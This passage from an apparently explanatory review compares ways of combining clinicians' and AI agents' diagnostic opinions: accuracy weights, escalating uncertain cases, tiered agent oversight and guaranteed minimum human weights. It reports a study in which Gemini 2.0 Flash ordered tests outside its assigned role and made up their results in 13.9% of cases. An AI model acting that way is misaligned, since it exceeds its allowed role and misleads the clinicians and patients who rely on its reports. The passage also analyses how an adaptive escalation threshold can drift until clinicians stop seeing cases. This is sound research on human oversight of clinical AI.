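Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model, and mixed groups did better than groups of physicians alone or models alone, because physicians and models make different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. For a group of a given size, including one of the two best models helped more than including another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

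This is good evidence for counting the clinician's opinion, but weaker evidence for weighting it by accuracy. The weighted rule beat equal weights in most comparisons, but mixed groups with equal weights still generally outperformed individual physicians and models, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining the two. Because the physicians all had the same weight, the study can't show whether distinguishing better diagnosticians from worse ones is worthwhile. Residents, fellows and attending physicians performed similarly, which suggests that seniority would be a poor substitute for a record of accuracy.

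Zöller and colleagues think the improvement they found is probably an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value, so very common and straightforward cases are probably underrepresented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary of the research, says it is also uncertain whether staff and patients would accept such systems. Doctors may well object if five programs can outvote them about a patient only they have examined.

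### A separate weight for each disease

One weight per participant is crude, because a doctor can be good at finding one disease and bad at finding another. CentaurMD (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns separate human and AI weights for each disease. This could matter because the radiologists in its chest X-ray data found about 83% of airspace opacities (hazy areas in the lungs) but only about 42% of fractures.

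For each disease, a small neural network uses the image features and the human and AI answers to calculate two weights, one for the doctor's yes-or-no answer and one for the AI's probability. The system then adjusts the weights using a confusion matrix of the doctors' past errors, so that their answer counts for more on diseases they usually recognize. It compares the weighted average with a cut-off chosen for that disease. Because the weights depend partly on the image, they can differ between two patients with the same suspected disease. This partly answers the complaint that a formula treats every case alike, but it wouldn't help if the image came from last year's scan.

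Zhang and colleagues tested CentaurMD with three sets of data:

- 4,375 chest X-rays with labels from 22 radiologists, covering four conditions
- 827 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with labels from three cardiologists, covering six conditions
- 5,435 retinal angiograms (images of blood vessels in the eye), covering six kinds of abnormality

For the X-rays and electrocardiograms, the human answers were labels that doctors had recorded earlier, not live decisions. For the angiograms, the original labels were unavailable, so the researchers simulated doctors who were right 90% of the time. The AI was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network from 2015. The table gives the percentage of disease labels that each method got wrong.

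| Data | Human alone | AI alone | Kerrigan and colleagues' method | CentaurMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 7.1% | 8.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.67% | 0.93% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Retinal angiograms | 10.8% | 17.1% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

CentaurMD had the fewest errors in all three tests, fewer than either the human or the AI. But the older confusion-matrix method had achieved most of the improvement, so learning elaborate weights for each disease added relatively little. On the chest X-rays, CentaurMD scored 0.72 on a measure that balances missed diseases against false alarms. A method that assigns cases to either the human or the AI, instead of averaging their answers, scored 0.89.

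The cut-offs seem to matter more than the weights. When the researchers replaced the cut-offs with a uniform 0.5, the error rate on the chest X-rays rose from 6.1% to 82%. So CentaurMD's combined number is apparently not a probability in the ordinary sense. A clinician couldn't compare it with, for example, a treatment threshold that reflects a patient's fear of bleeding.

### Weights without a track record

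Several multi-agent systems use unequal weights that aren't based on anyone's diagnostic record. In *TeamMedAgents* (Mishra, Arvan and Zalake, 2026), the weights depend on role. The system recruits two to four specialist agents and ranks them by how relevant their specialty is to the question. With three agents, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One agent is the leader, and its contribution counts 1.5 times as much.

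If the leader is also the most relevant specialist, its weight becomes 0.75 against 0.5 for the other two combined. It would then decide any question with two possible answers alone, assuming the system treats all three as equally reliable. That would be sensible if the most relevant specialist were usually right, but relevance is only a proxy for accuracy. A cardiologist agent may be the most relevant for chest pain and still judge poorly whether the pain comes from the heart.

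TeamMedAgents also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and changes during the discussion based partly on the quality of the agent's reasoning and partly on whether it agrees with the emerging consensus. Rewarding agreement is risky because it penalizes agents for dissenting even when they are right, which could turn a small majority into a false consensus. In the myelolipoma case, such a rule would probably have reduced the influence of the two agents whose answer the moderator chose.

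With GPT-4o, the complete system averaged 77.6% on eight sets of medical questions, compared with 75.7% for MDAgents. Mishra and colleagues also tested each of its five parts separately, using a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, on 50 questions from each set. The part that includes the role weights averaged 52.0%, and the other four each averaged between 52.8% and 53.7%. These differences are too small to rank the parts, but they are not evidence that role weights are especially useful.

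MedCollab changes the weights during the discussion according to how well each agent supports its claims. In *MedCollab* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the specialist agents start with equal weights. Each agent has to link its proposed diagnosis to evidence from the patient's record and to medical knowledge. A verifier, which is another AI agent, scores the proposal from 0 to 1 for its support in the evidence, its support in medical knowledge, its plausibility and its freedom from contradictions. The average of these scores is the proposal's quality, and an agent's quality q is the average over its proposals. After each round, the system multiplies the agent's weight by

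exp(−0.8 × (1 − q))

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the verifier gives the imaging agent a quality of 0.9, the laboratory agent 0.7 and the history agent 0.4. After one round, their weights are 0.40, 0.34 and 0.27. If the scores stay the same for four rounds, which is the maximum, the weights become 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12.

This has an advantage over a fixed record, because an agent can lose influence when it argues badly about the patient at hand. But the verifier measures how well an agent has supported a diagnosis, not whether the diagnosis is right. If the verifier and the specialists share an error about a disease, the verifier will score them highly for repeating it. A clinician with good judgment might also score poorly, because a comment like "doesn't look like a clot to me", written after examining the patient, gives the verifier almost nothing to assess.

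With GPT-4o as the underlying model, MedCollab identified the correct main diagnosis in 76.9% of cases from ClinicalBench, a collection of 1,500 clinical cases, compared with 68.7% for the best competing system. On 983 hospital cases, the lead was smaller, 57.7% to 55.0%. When Zhan and colleagues removed the whole checking procedure, accuracy on ClinicalBench fell to 49.7%, below the 65.5% that GPT-4o achieved on its own, so the procedure clearly matters. But because the procedure filters out unsupported diagnoses as well as changing the weights, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the weights. No clinician took part in the diagnoses of either MedCollab or TeamMedAgents.

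### Short records and new models

Real track records are difficult to get for individual clinicians. If the embolism clinician's accuracy of 0.75 comes from 15 correct diagnoses in 20 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 0.51 to 0.91. With the agents' weights unchanged, the clinician's share of the vote could reasonably be anything from 0.01 to 0.39. With 150 correct out of 200, the range for that share narrows to roughly 0.18 to 0.28. A confusion matrix needs even more data, because it divides the record by disease and by type of error.

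In *ActiveHAI*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy the confusion-matrix method loses when few of a doctor's past grades are available. One test combined an ophthalmologist's recorded grades of diabetic eye disease with the output of an AI, EfficientNet-B1. The doctor alone was right 51.8% of the time and the AI 48.9%. The method was right 62.6% of the time with all of the doctor's available grades, but 53.8% with only three past grades for each stage of the disease, barely better than the doctor alone. A test with a pathologist's readings of colon slides showed a similar drop, from 76.0% to 69.0%.

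ActiveHAI is designed to work with fewer labels from the doctor. It chooses which past cases the doctor should label and uses the features of each image to help estimate how reliable the doctor's answer is. With three labels for each stage, it reached 58.0% on the eye images, recovering nearly half of the lost accuracy. However, both tests used equal numbers of cases from every category, while hospitals see some diseases more often than others.

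Rare diseases are the hardest case for weighting by measured accuracy. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians' unaided accuracy was most fragile on rare diseases, so a doctor's overall record probably overstates their reliability on them. But a record limited to one rare disease might contain only two patients. Statisticians usually handle a short record by pulling it towards the average for similar doctors. That is reasonable, but the weight then reflects the profession more than the individual doctor, much like the shared weight that Zöller and colleagues gave their physicians.

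Long records can also be misleading. If a clinician rules out a clot and sends the patient home, the hospital may never learn whether that was right. Clinicians who take on the most difficult patients will look less accurate than colleagues with easier ones. A fair comparison requires clinicians and agents to diagnose the same cases with known answers.

Accuracy is much easier to measure for an agent than for a doctor, because a hospital can run an agent on thousands of stored cases overnight. The hospital would need to repeat these tests regularly, since a company can replace the model behind an agent at any time and the old results may not apply to the new model. The new model may also be worse. In tests by Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4.1 diagnosed 74.0% of patients correctly, while its predecessor GPT-4o diagnosed 76.5%. But GPT-4.1 was slightly better at interpreting laboratory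 results, so an update could justify raising an agent's weight for one task and lowering it for another.

### The optimization paradox

Those tests come from *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, which raises a more basic doubt about records. Bedi and colleagues used the files of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflammation of pouches in the colon). They split the diagnostic work among three agents. One chose which examinations and tests to request, another classified the laboratory results as high, normal or low, and the third made the diagnosis.

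The researchers first tested eight models on all three tasks, using half of the cases apart from a few they had set aside. They then built a system from the best model for each task, with GPT-4o requesting tests, GPT-4.1 interpreting results and Gemini 2.0 Flash making the diagnosis. On the other half of the cases, this system was right 67.7% of the time. The best multi-agent system, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two tasks and GPT-4o for the diagnosis, reached 77.4%. The best model working alone reached 75.6%.

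The failures occurred at the handover between agents. GPT-4o sometimes stopped requesting tests too early, leaving out essential ones such as scans for pancreatitis. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried to order the missing tests itself, which it was not supposed to do, and made up the results. It did this in 13.9% of cases, whereas the best system had invented results in 0.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best diagnostic record of the eight models, but that record came from cases in which it gathered its own information.

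The study is only indirect evidence about weighted voting, because its agents worked in sequence without voting and no clinician took part. Supporters of accuracy weights can also reply that it doesn't show good measures are useless, since the researchers chose the test-requesting agent by a poor one. They scored agents on how much of the recommended workup they covered per test requested, a ratio that favors agents that request few tests. Across all the systems, that ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy.

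Even with a better measure, part of the problem would remain, because a participant's accuracy depends on the setting. A clinician who was right 75% of the time after examining patients and choosing the tests may do much worse when reading an agent's summary that leaves something out. Combining independent opinions avoids some of this if the clinician sees the patient and the original data. If the clinician depends on the agents for information, a hospital would have to measure every participant's accuracy in the combined system, and measure it again whenever one of the agents changes.

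## The view that the clinician should be called in for uncertain cases

Weighting opinions by accuracy requires the clinician to give an opinion on every patient, including the many the agents would diagnose correctly on their own. Supporters of escalation think this wastes the clinician's time. A clinician with two hours for 60 cases has two minutes for each. If the agents settle 48 of them, the clinician has ten minutes for each of the other 12, which may be long enough to reopen the scan or call the patient.

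A doctor who has to review every case may also not review any of them well. In the guardrailed AMIE trial, the physicians' edits lowered the rated quality of the diagnoses more often than they raised it. According to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, a review of the field, interruptions such as AI alerts fragment doctors' work, make them less efficient and lead to clinical errors. Escalating a case also interrupts the doctor, so a system that escalates uncertain cases has to choose them well.

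### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call one version of this idea learning to defer. A program learns from past cases when to give its own answer and when to pass the case to a person. Let a be the AI's chance of being right about a case, h the clinician's chance, and c the cost of the clinician's time on the same scale. The program should defer when

h − a > c

Whether the program should defer depends on how much more likely the clinician is to be right than the AI. Suppose c is 0.05. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right about a possible embolism and the clinician has an 85% chance, the program should defer. If the suspected clot is so small that both have a 60% chance, deferring would waste the clinician's time, even though the AI is uncertain. If the AI's chance is 90% and the clinician's is 97%, the program should defer even though the AI is fairly reliable.

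CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, applies this to medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues present the method in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC uses the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion at the time and the true diagnosis from each past case to find the range of scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. It then defers new cases in that range to a clinician. On a large set of UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each image and a further opinion settles disagreements. It didn't miss more cancers, and it would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, and the mammograms came from an existing dataset, so the result doesn't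 show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the deferred cases.

A 2025 system for measuring liver fibrosis (scarring) from CT scans takes the same approach. It reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early fibrosis, so dividing the cases between them could improve diagnosis. Both systems pair clinicians with a single AI. When there are several agents, disagreement among them can also signal that a case needs a clinician.

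### How HetMedAgent chooses cases

*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, which combines a general language model with smaller specialist models that each analyze one kind of medical data. The main experiments used GPT-4o as the language model and two specialist models, one that interpreted written reports of echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) and one that interpreted images of electrocardiograms.

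GPT-4o first identifies the clinical questions and activates the specialists that can handle the available data. Each specialist writes a finding with a confidence score, c, between 0 and 1. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) as it wrote the finding. This measures how predictable the wording was to the model, so a stock phrase such as "normal sinus rhythm" could score high even when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that c doesn't measure clinical correctness.

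Next, the system compares the findings. It converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the similarity of each pair, on a scale from −1 to 1. Specialist i's conflict score is

δᵢ = 1 − the average of (1 + similarity) / 2 over the other specialists

The score is 0 when a specialist's finding means the same as all the others. The specialist's weight is proportional to cᵢ × (1 − δᵢ), and the weights add up to 1.

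GPT-4o then reads the findings, with the weights written beside them, and produces a preliminary decision and a three-step explanation. Since no formula combines the findings, GPT-4o could in principle ignore the weights. To check whether it did, Wang and colleagues swapped the two specialists' weights. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.773 to 0.727. When they removed the weights instead, it fell to 0.749. The weights evidently influence the decision, but nobody can tell exactly how much from the way GPT-4o combines the findings.

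Finally, the system calculates its uncertainty as the average of three numbers:

- 1 minus the highest confidence among the specialists
- the average conflict score
- 1 minus the average similarity between consecutive steps of the explanation

If the result is above a threshold, initially 0.5, the system sends the case to a clinician with the preliminary decision and the explanation. Otherwise it issues the decision as a recommendation, which a clinician still has the authority to override.

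Suppose HetMedAgent handled a version of the embolism case in which the imaging and laboratory agents report a probable clot, but the history agent reports probable heart failure. All three have a confidence of 0.8. The first two findings have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the third. The conflict scores are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, which gives the first two agents weights of about 0.36 each and the history agent 0.29. If the steps of the explanation have an average similarity of 0.75, the uncertainty is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.25. This is well below the threshold, so the system doesn't escalate the case, and the clinician who knew that another hospital had treated the same symptoms as heart failure might not have a chance to report it.

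The similarities in this example are invented, but the average conflict score of 0.30 is close to the heart study's average of 0.28. The example also shows that the formula gives less weight to whichever agent disagrees with the others, even if that agent is right. This couldn't happen in the heart study because it had only two specialists. Their conflict scores were always equal and cancelled out, so the weights depended on confidence alone. Wang and colleagues leave tests with more than two specialists to future work.

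### HetMedAgent's results

The researchers tested the system on 613 cases from 514 patients, using three prediction tasks. The first was whether the patient would be admitted to hospital for cardiovascular disease within 180 days. The second, for the 305 cases where this happened, was whether the cause was heart failure or something else. The third was whether a future cardiovascular admission would be severe, meaning a stay of six days or more.

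The table gives F1 scores achieved without a clinician's help. MedAgents, the best competing system, is an earlier design in which language models play medical roles. The last two columns come from a run in which the threshold changed over time.

| Task | MedAgents | HetMedAgent, all cases | Cases not escalated | Escalated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission within 180 days | 0.789 | 0.844 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
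| Cause of admission | 0.708 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| Severity | 0.653 | 0.719 | 0.783 | 0.463 |

GPT-4o without the specialist models averaged 0.625 across the tasks, compared with 0.773 for the full system, so the specialists contributed a great deal. HetMedAgent performed much worse on the cases it escalated than on the others, which shows that the uncertainty score identified difficult cases.

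However, Wang and colleagues used the correct answers from the dataset in place of feedback from a real clinician. Whether escalation improves decisions depends on h − a, and this study measured only a, the AI's term. Cases that are difficult for the system may also be difficult for cardiologists, particularly when the task is to predict how long a patient will stay in hospital.

### What happens to the threshold

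At the fixed threshold of 0.5, HetMedAgent escalated 114 of the 613 cases. It can also adjust the threshold after each escalated case:

threshold ← threshold + 0.001(1 − 2m)

Here m is 1 if the clinician changed the preliminary decision and 0 if they accepted it. Each change lowers the threshold by 0.001, so more cases go to clinicians, and each acceptance raises it by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues don't analyze this rule's long-term effect, but it can be worked out from the formula. If clinicians change a fraction q of the escalated decisions, the expected step is 0.001(1 − 2q), so the system becomes more autonomous whenever q is below one half. Even if a clinician were correcting 40% of the decisions that reached them, the system would start sending them fewer.

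Automation bias makes this worse by lowering q. Suppose 60% of the escalated decisions are wrong, and the clinician never changes a correct one. If the clinician accepts a fraction b of the wrong decisions, then q = 0.6 × (1 − b).

| Wrong decisions the clinician accepts (b) | Decisions changed (q) | Expected threshold after 500 escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
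| 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The system becomes more cautious if the clinician is attentive, but more autonomous if the clinician accepts more than a sixth of its errors. Accepting a decision out of deference has the same effect under the rule as accepting it because it is right.

The table is based on the assumption that the proportion of wrong decisions stays the same, which is probably too pessimistic. As the threshold rises, only the most uncertain cases reach the clinician, and a larger share of those decisions is presumably wrong. The threshold stops rising when clinicians change half of the decisions they see. With an attentive clinician, half of the escalated decisions must be wrong for that to happen. With b = 0.25, two thirds must be wrong, and with b = 0.5, all of them. If b is higher still, the threshold keeps rising. In Skitka's flight simulation, students followed the aid about 65%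 of the time when the instruments contradicted it. Clinicians may well do better, but at that rate the threshold would never stop rising.

The paper doesn't set an upper limit on the threshold. It proposes, as future work, limiting the size of each update, but that would only slow the drift. If the threshold rises above every uncertainty score the system produces, the system stops escalating cases. Since the threshold changes only after an escalated case, it would then stay there until somebody reset it.

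The threshold seems to have risen even in the simulation, where the clinician had the correct answers and no automation bias. The system escalated 97 cases with the adjustable threshold, 17 fewer than with the fixed one. If the uncertainty scores were the same in both runs, the adjustable threshold must have risen above 0.5 at some point, because otherwise the system would have escalated at least the same 114 cases. With so few escalations, the threshold can't have moved by more than 0.097, so the concern is mainly about a system that runs for years.

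A hospital could fix much of this. It could raise the threshold by 0.0001 after an acceptance and lower it by 0.0009 after a change, which would balance the rule at q = 0.1 instead of 0.5. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would prevent escalation from stopping altogether. The clinician could also diagnose the case before seeing the preliminary decision, so that an acceptance reflected real agreement. An experiment with clinicians on withholding uncertain AI advice, discussed later under designs that reduce automation bias, tests a similar idea.

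### Agents that review agents

Another way to save a clinician's time is to have other agents review a case first. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges language-model agents in three tiers, modeled on how a nurse might refer a problem to a physician and the physician to a specialist.

One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns the recruited agents to tiers, with at most three in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate the case to the next tier. One agent's recommendation is enough to escalate, but the next tier can refuse. Second-tier agents accepted 85.0% of escalations, and third-tier agents accepted 70.1%. A final agent reads all the opinions and makes the decision, and the system can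 ask for human review.

Kim and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and report that it beat the alternatives on four of five medical safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on a set of triage questions, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods. The benchmarks cover skills such as refusing harmful requests and making ethical choices in triage, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. Removing the first-tier agents reduced safety the most, and using the strongest models only in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense, because an error that the first tier misses may never reach the other tiers.

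Six doctors also took part in a study of 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decisions before seeing the system's, and were right 51.8% of the time on average. The system was right in eight scenarios alone and in 12 with the doctors' feedback, which never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This is encouraging, but four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight even if feedback were equally likely to help or harm. The doctors agreed moderately well about when human review was necessary, but hardly at all about whether the system's final recommendations were appropriate.

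*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes CAMP, a diagnostic system that doesn't involve a clinician. Three specialist agents vote to keep or refuse each possible diagnosis, or abstain if it is outside their expertise. When the votes conflict, an "attending physician", also a language model, weighs the arguments. On 2,000 hospital cases with Llama-3.1-70B, CAMP had an F1 score of 87.5 out of 100, compared with 85.8 for majority voting. A hospital that favored escalation could send the conflicts to a real physician instead. It could also send cases where most of the agents abstain, since those abstentions suggest that the panel lacks the relevant expertise.

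### Confident errors

The main weakness of escalating only uncertain cases is that the clinician never sees errors when the agents are confident and agree. Suppose the embolism patient does have a clot, but all three agents report that the lungs are clear, each with a confidence of 0.95. If their conflict scores are 0.05 and the explanation is coherent, HetMedAgent's uncertainty would be about 0.07, and the patient would be sent home. This is an omission error, and even a vigilant clinician would miss the clot if they reviewed only flagged cases.

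The problem is worst when the agents agree on a wrong answer. Adding tiers of reviewers doesn't necessarily solve it, because agents may make correlated errors, a risk Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their own system.

HetMedAgent's results allow a rough estimate of how many errors escalation could leave uncorrected. An F1 score is closely related to the error rate when about half of the cases are positive, as they were for admission within 180 days. Treating the scores of 0.890 and 0.543 as accuracies gives about 57 errors among the 516 cases that the system didn't escalate and 44 among the 97 that it did. By this estimate, a clinician who corrected every error in the escalated cases would still have left more than half of all errors in place. For severity, the same calculation gives about 112 errors in the cases that weren't escalated and 52 in those that were.

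One reply is that systems can escalate dangerous cases as well as uncertain ones. Tiered Agentic Oversight does this to some extent. It tended to request human review when its final agent was more confident, and confidence above about 0.9 mostly occurred in cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. Wang and colleagues propose adjusting HetMedAgent's threshold according to severity in future. Escalating by severity would help a patient who is obviously in danger, but not one whose clot every agent mistakes for a harmless strain.

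Learning to defer can do better on errors that recur. If past records show that clinicians often catch clots that the AI confidently rules out, CoDoC's method can defer cases in that range of scores. A related approach predicts when a clinician would disagree with the AI. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) tested this with data from a chest X-ray aid already in use, where radiologists disagreed with the AI 6.5% of the time on average. The expected reduction in workload was only 4.8%, even if just 5% of disagreements on urgent findings received a second reading. This method also depends on the radiologists' independence, because if they accepted the AI's mistakes out of automation bias, the program would learn to predict agreement on similar cases.

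A more general remedy is to send clinicians a random sample of the cases that the system didn't escalate. They would diagnose these without seeing the agents' answers, and ideally without knowing which cases were audits. The hospital could then estimate how often the agents were confidently wrong, and escalate more cases if necessary. Audits would also provide feedback even if the system stopped escalating cases.

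But audits are much better at measuring hidden errors than at catching them. A 5% audit catches only about one in 20 of the agents' hidden errors, and only if the auditing clinician gets those cases right. Rare errors also take a long time to show up. If the agents were wrong in 1% of the cases they didn't escalate, the hospital would need to audit about 300 of those cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. In the heart study, a 5% audit would have added 26 cases to the clinician's 97, about a quarter more to review.

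## The view that the clinician should have a guaranteed minimum weight

Under escalation, the clinician never sees a patient whose clot all the agents have confidently missed. A guaranteed minimum weight would give the clinician a say in every diagnosis, including that patient's. The clinician's formal weight would be the larger of the minimum and the weight that measured accuracy justifies, and the agents would divide the rest in proportion to their own weights.

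In the embolism example, the clinician's estimate is 0.20 and the agents' mean is 0.75. With a minimum weight of 0.40 for the clinician, the weighted average is 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.53. This is lower than the 0.61 from equal weights, but the hospital would still act as if there were a clot.

### Vetoes, reviews and overrides

Three better-known safeguards resemble a minimum weight. A veto lets the clinician block a result without replacing it. The clinician in the embolism case could use a veto to stop the hospital from giving anticoagulants, but if the agents had missed a clot, a veto wouldn't get the patient treated.

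Mandatory review requires a clinician to look at the output before anyone acts on it. This guarantees some attention, but it doesn't guarantee that the clinician influences the decision, since a clinician who approves everything has complied.

A right to override is more powerful than a minimum weight because the clinician can replace the result entirely. But it has an effect only when the clinician notices a problem and decides to act. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) uses "human override" for something weaker, a way for a patient or clinician to request that a health professional review the AI's output before it takes effect.

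A minimum weight applies without anyone having to object, but the AI agents can still outvote the clinician. It also requires a clinician to be present, so guaranteeing a radiologist 40% of the decision would have little effect in a clinic without one. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with CAD4TB, software that reads chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce and can run with no trained reader on site.

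No published diagnostic system or clinical trial seems to set a numerical minimum for the clinician's weight. The view is therefore a proposal, and its effect on real diagnoses is unknown.

Some systems have other numerical limits. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), specialist agents rank their top three diagnoses, which earn three, two and one points. The system multiplies the points by each agent's credibility score, but caps that score at twice the panel's median. The cap stops one agent from dominating, but it wouldn't protect a participant with a low score. If a clinician with a score of 0.1 joined three agents with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the cap would be 1.6. It would affect nobody, and the clinician would have 4% of the total weight.

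The *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025), designed for cancer care, requires agreement among its agents, with a threshold of 0.7 for Kendall's W, a measure of how closely several rankings agree. The paper also calls for careful human oversight, but its conclusion doesn't quantify it.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) comes closer to setting a limit for people and machines together. One of its worked examples has five physicians and three AI agents, and includes a loop in which two agents pass their work to a physician, who sends corrections back. The loop scores 2.475, and accountability is possible only if the score is at least 1. However, the score depends on how autonomous the agents are, not on how much a physician's diagnosis counts.

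The nearest match to a guaranteed minimum weight comes from the economics of organizations. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) considers a minimum human share of the work, rather than a minimum weight for human judgment. In its model, the cheapest arrangement gives a whole task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs least after allowing for risk. Once an AI becomes cheaper than a person, the person's share drops to zero, or to the minimum if there is one.

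### Why the clinician's share might shrink

In the earlier voting example, where the weights depended on accuracy, the clinician had 0.23 of the total weight. That share would fall to 0.11 if all three agents improved to 95% accuracy and the clinician stayed at 75%. The clinician's vote would then never change a diagnosis, because any two agents that agreed would outweigh the clinician and the third agent combined. Accuracy-based weights can therefore leave the clinician with no influence while the clinician's weight is still well above zero.

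Supporters of accuracy weights would say this is right, since the agents are better. But if the hospital added three more agents with an accuracy of 0.80, the clinician's share would drop from 0.23 to 0.12, even if the new agents were the same model with different instructions and so added hardly any evidence. The number of agents is partly up to whoever builds the system, and it seems odd for that choice to halve the clinician's share.

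Bad luck in a short record can also reduce a clinician's weight. A clinician who noticed that their opinion no longer mattered might then examine patients less carefully, which would lower their accuracy and reduce their weight again. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but a guaranteed minimum would limit the damage if it did.

### Protection against shared failures

Accuracy weights come from past cases, so they can't reflect a new failure. Suppose a company updates the model behind all three agents, and the new version misreads scans from one brand of scanner. The agents may all be wrong about the same patients, while their weights still reflect their earlier accuracy. The clinician's mistakes have different causes, so guaranteeing the clinician a minimum weight gives some protection when the agents fail together.

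*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) gives this worry some support. In the systems it examined, the steps that combined the agents' opinions increasingly relied on shared answers or role labels instead of rechecking the facts of the case, and correct minority opinions could be lost. But the paper recommends judging the quality of the evidence rather than letting an authoritative role label decide. This counts against a minimum human weight, which gives the clinician influence because of their role.

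A guaranteed minimum also gives only partial protection when the agents are wrong. Suppose the patient does have a clot and the clinician gives a probability of 0.80, but the agents all give 0.05. With an accuracy-based share of 0.23 for the clinician, the weighted average is 0.22. A minimum of 0.40 raises it to 0.35, which might lead the hospital to order another scan but is still well below the threshold for treatment. The clinician's weight would have to be above 0.60 to change the diagnosis. In a vote, a minimum below 0.5 would not let the clinician outvote agents that all agree, so it would not prevent the false consensus it is meant to guard against.

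### Keeping clinicians in practice

Clinicians whose opinions always count have a reason to keep forming them, so they may keep the skills needed to catch the agents' mistakes. The best evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, but that evidence concerns a single AI adviser, not a group of agents.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The system, ENDO-AID CADe from Olympus, marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. After its introduction, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the doctor used it.

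The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the AI system was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds.

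All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without help. However, the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. Sánchez points out that the season, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so there is no sign that the doctors missed more of the most worrying growths.

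Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear change in how often 13 doctors in Norway detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with version 2 of the GI Genius software, and then without it again.

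| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs. before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in that group. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a moderate decline, but not quite one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

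The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. But hospitals are more likely to resemble the Polish centers, where doctors keep using it.

Neither study is strong evidence for a minimum weight. The software only marked possible polyps, and the doctors decided what to do about them, so they already had more formal authority than any minimum would provide. In the Polish study, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced. If AI did cause the decline, neither formal authority nor regular unaided practice was enough to prevent it. A minimum weight would probably help only if it led clinicians to examine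 the evidence more carefully themselves, and nobody has tested that.

### What a minimum of 0.40 changes in a vote

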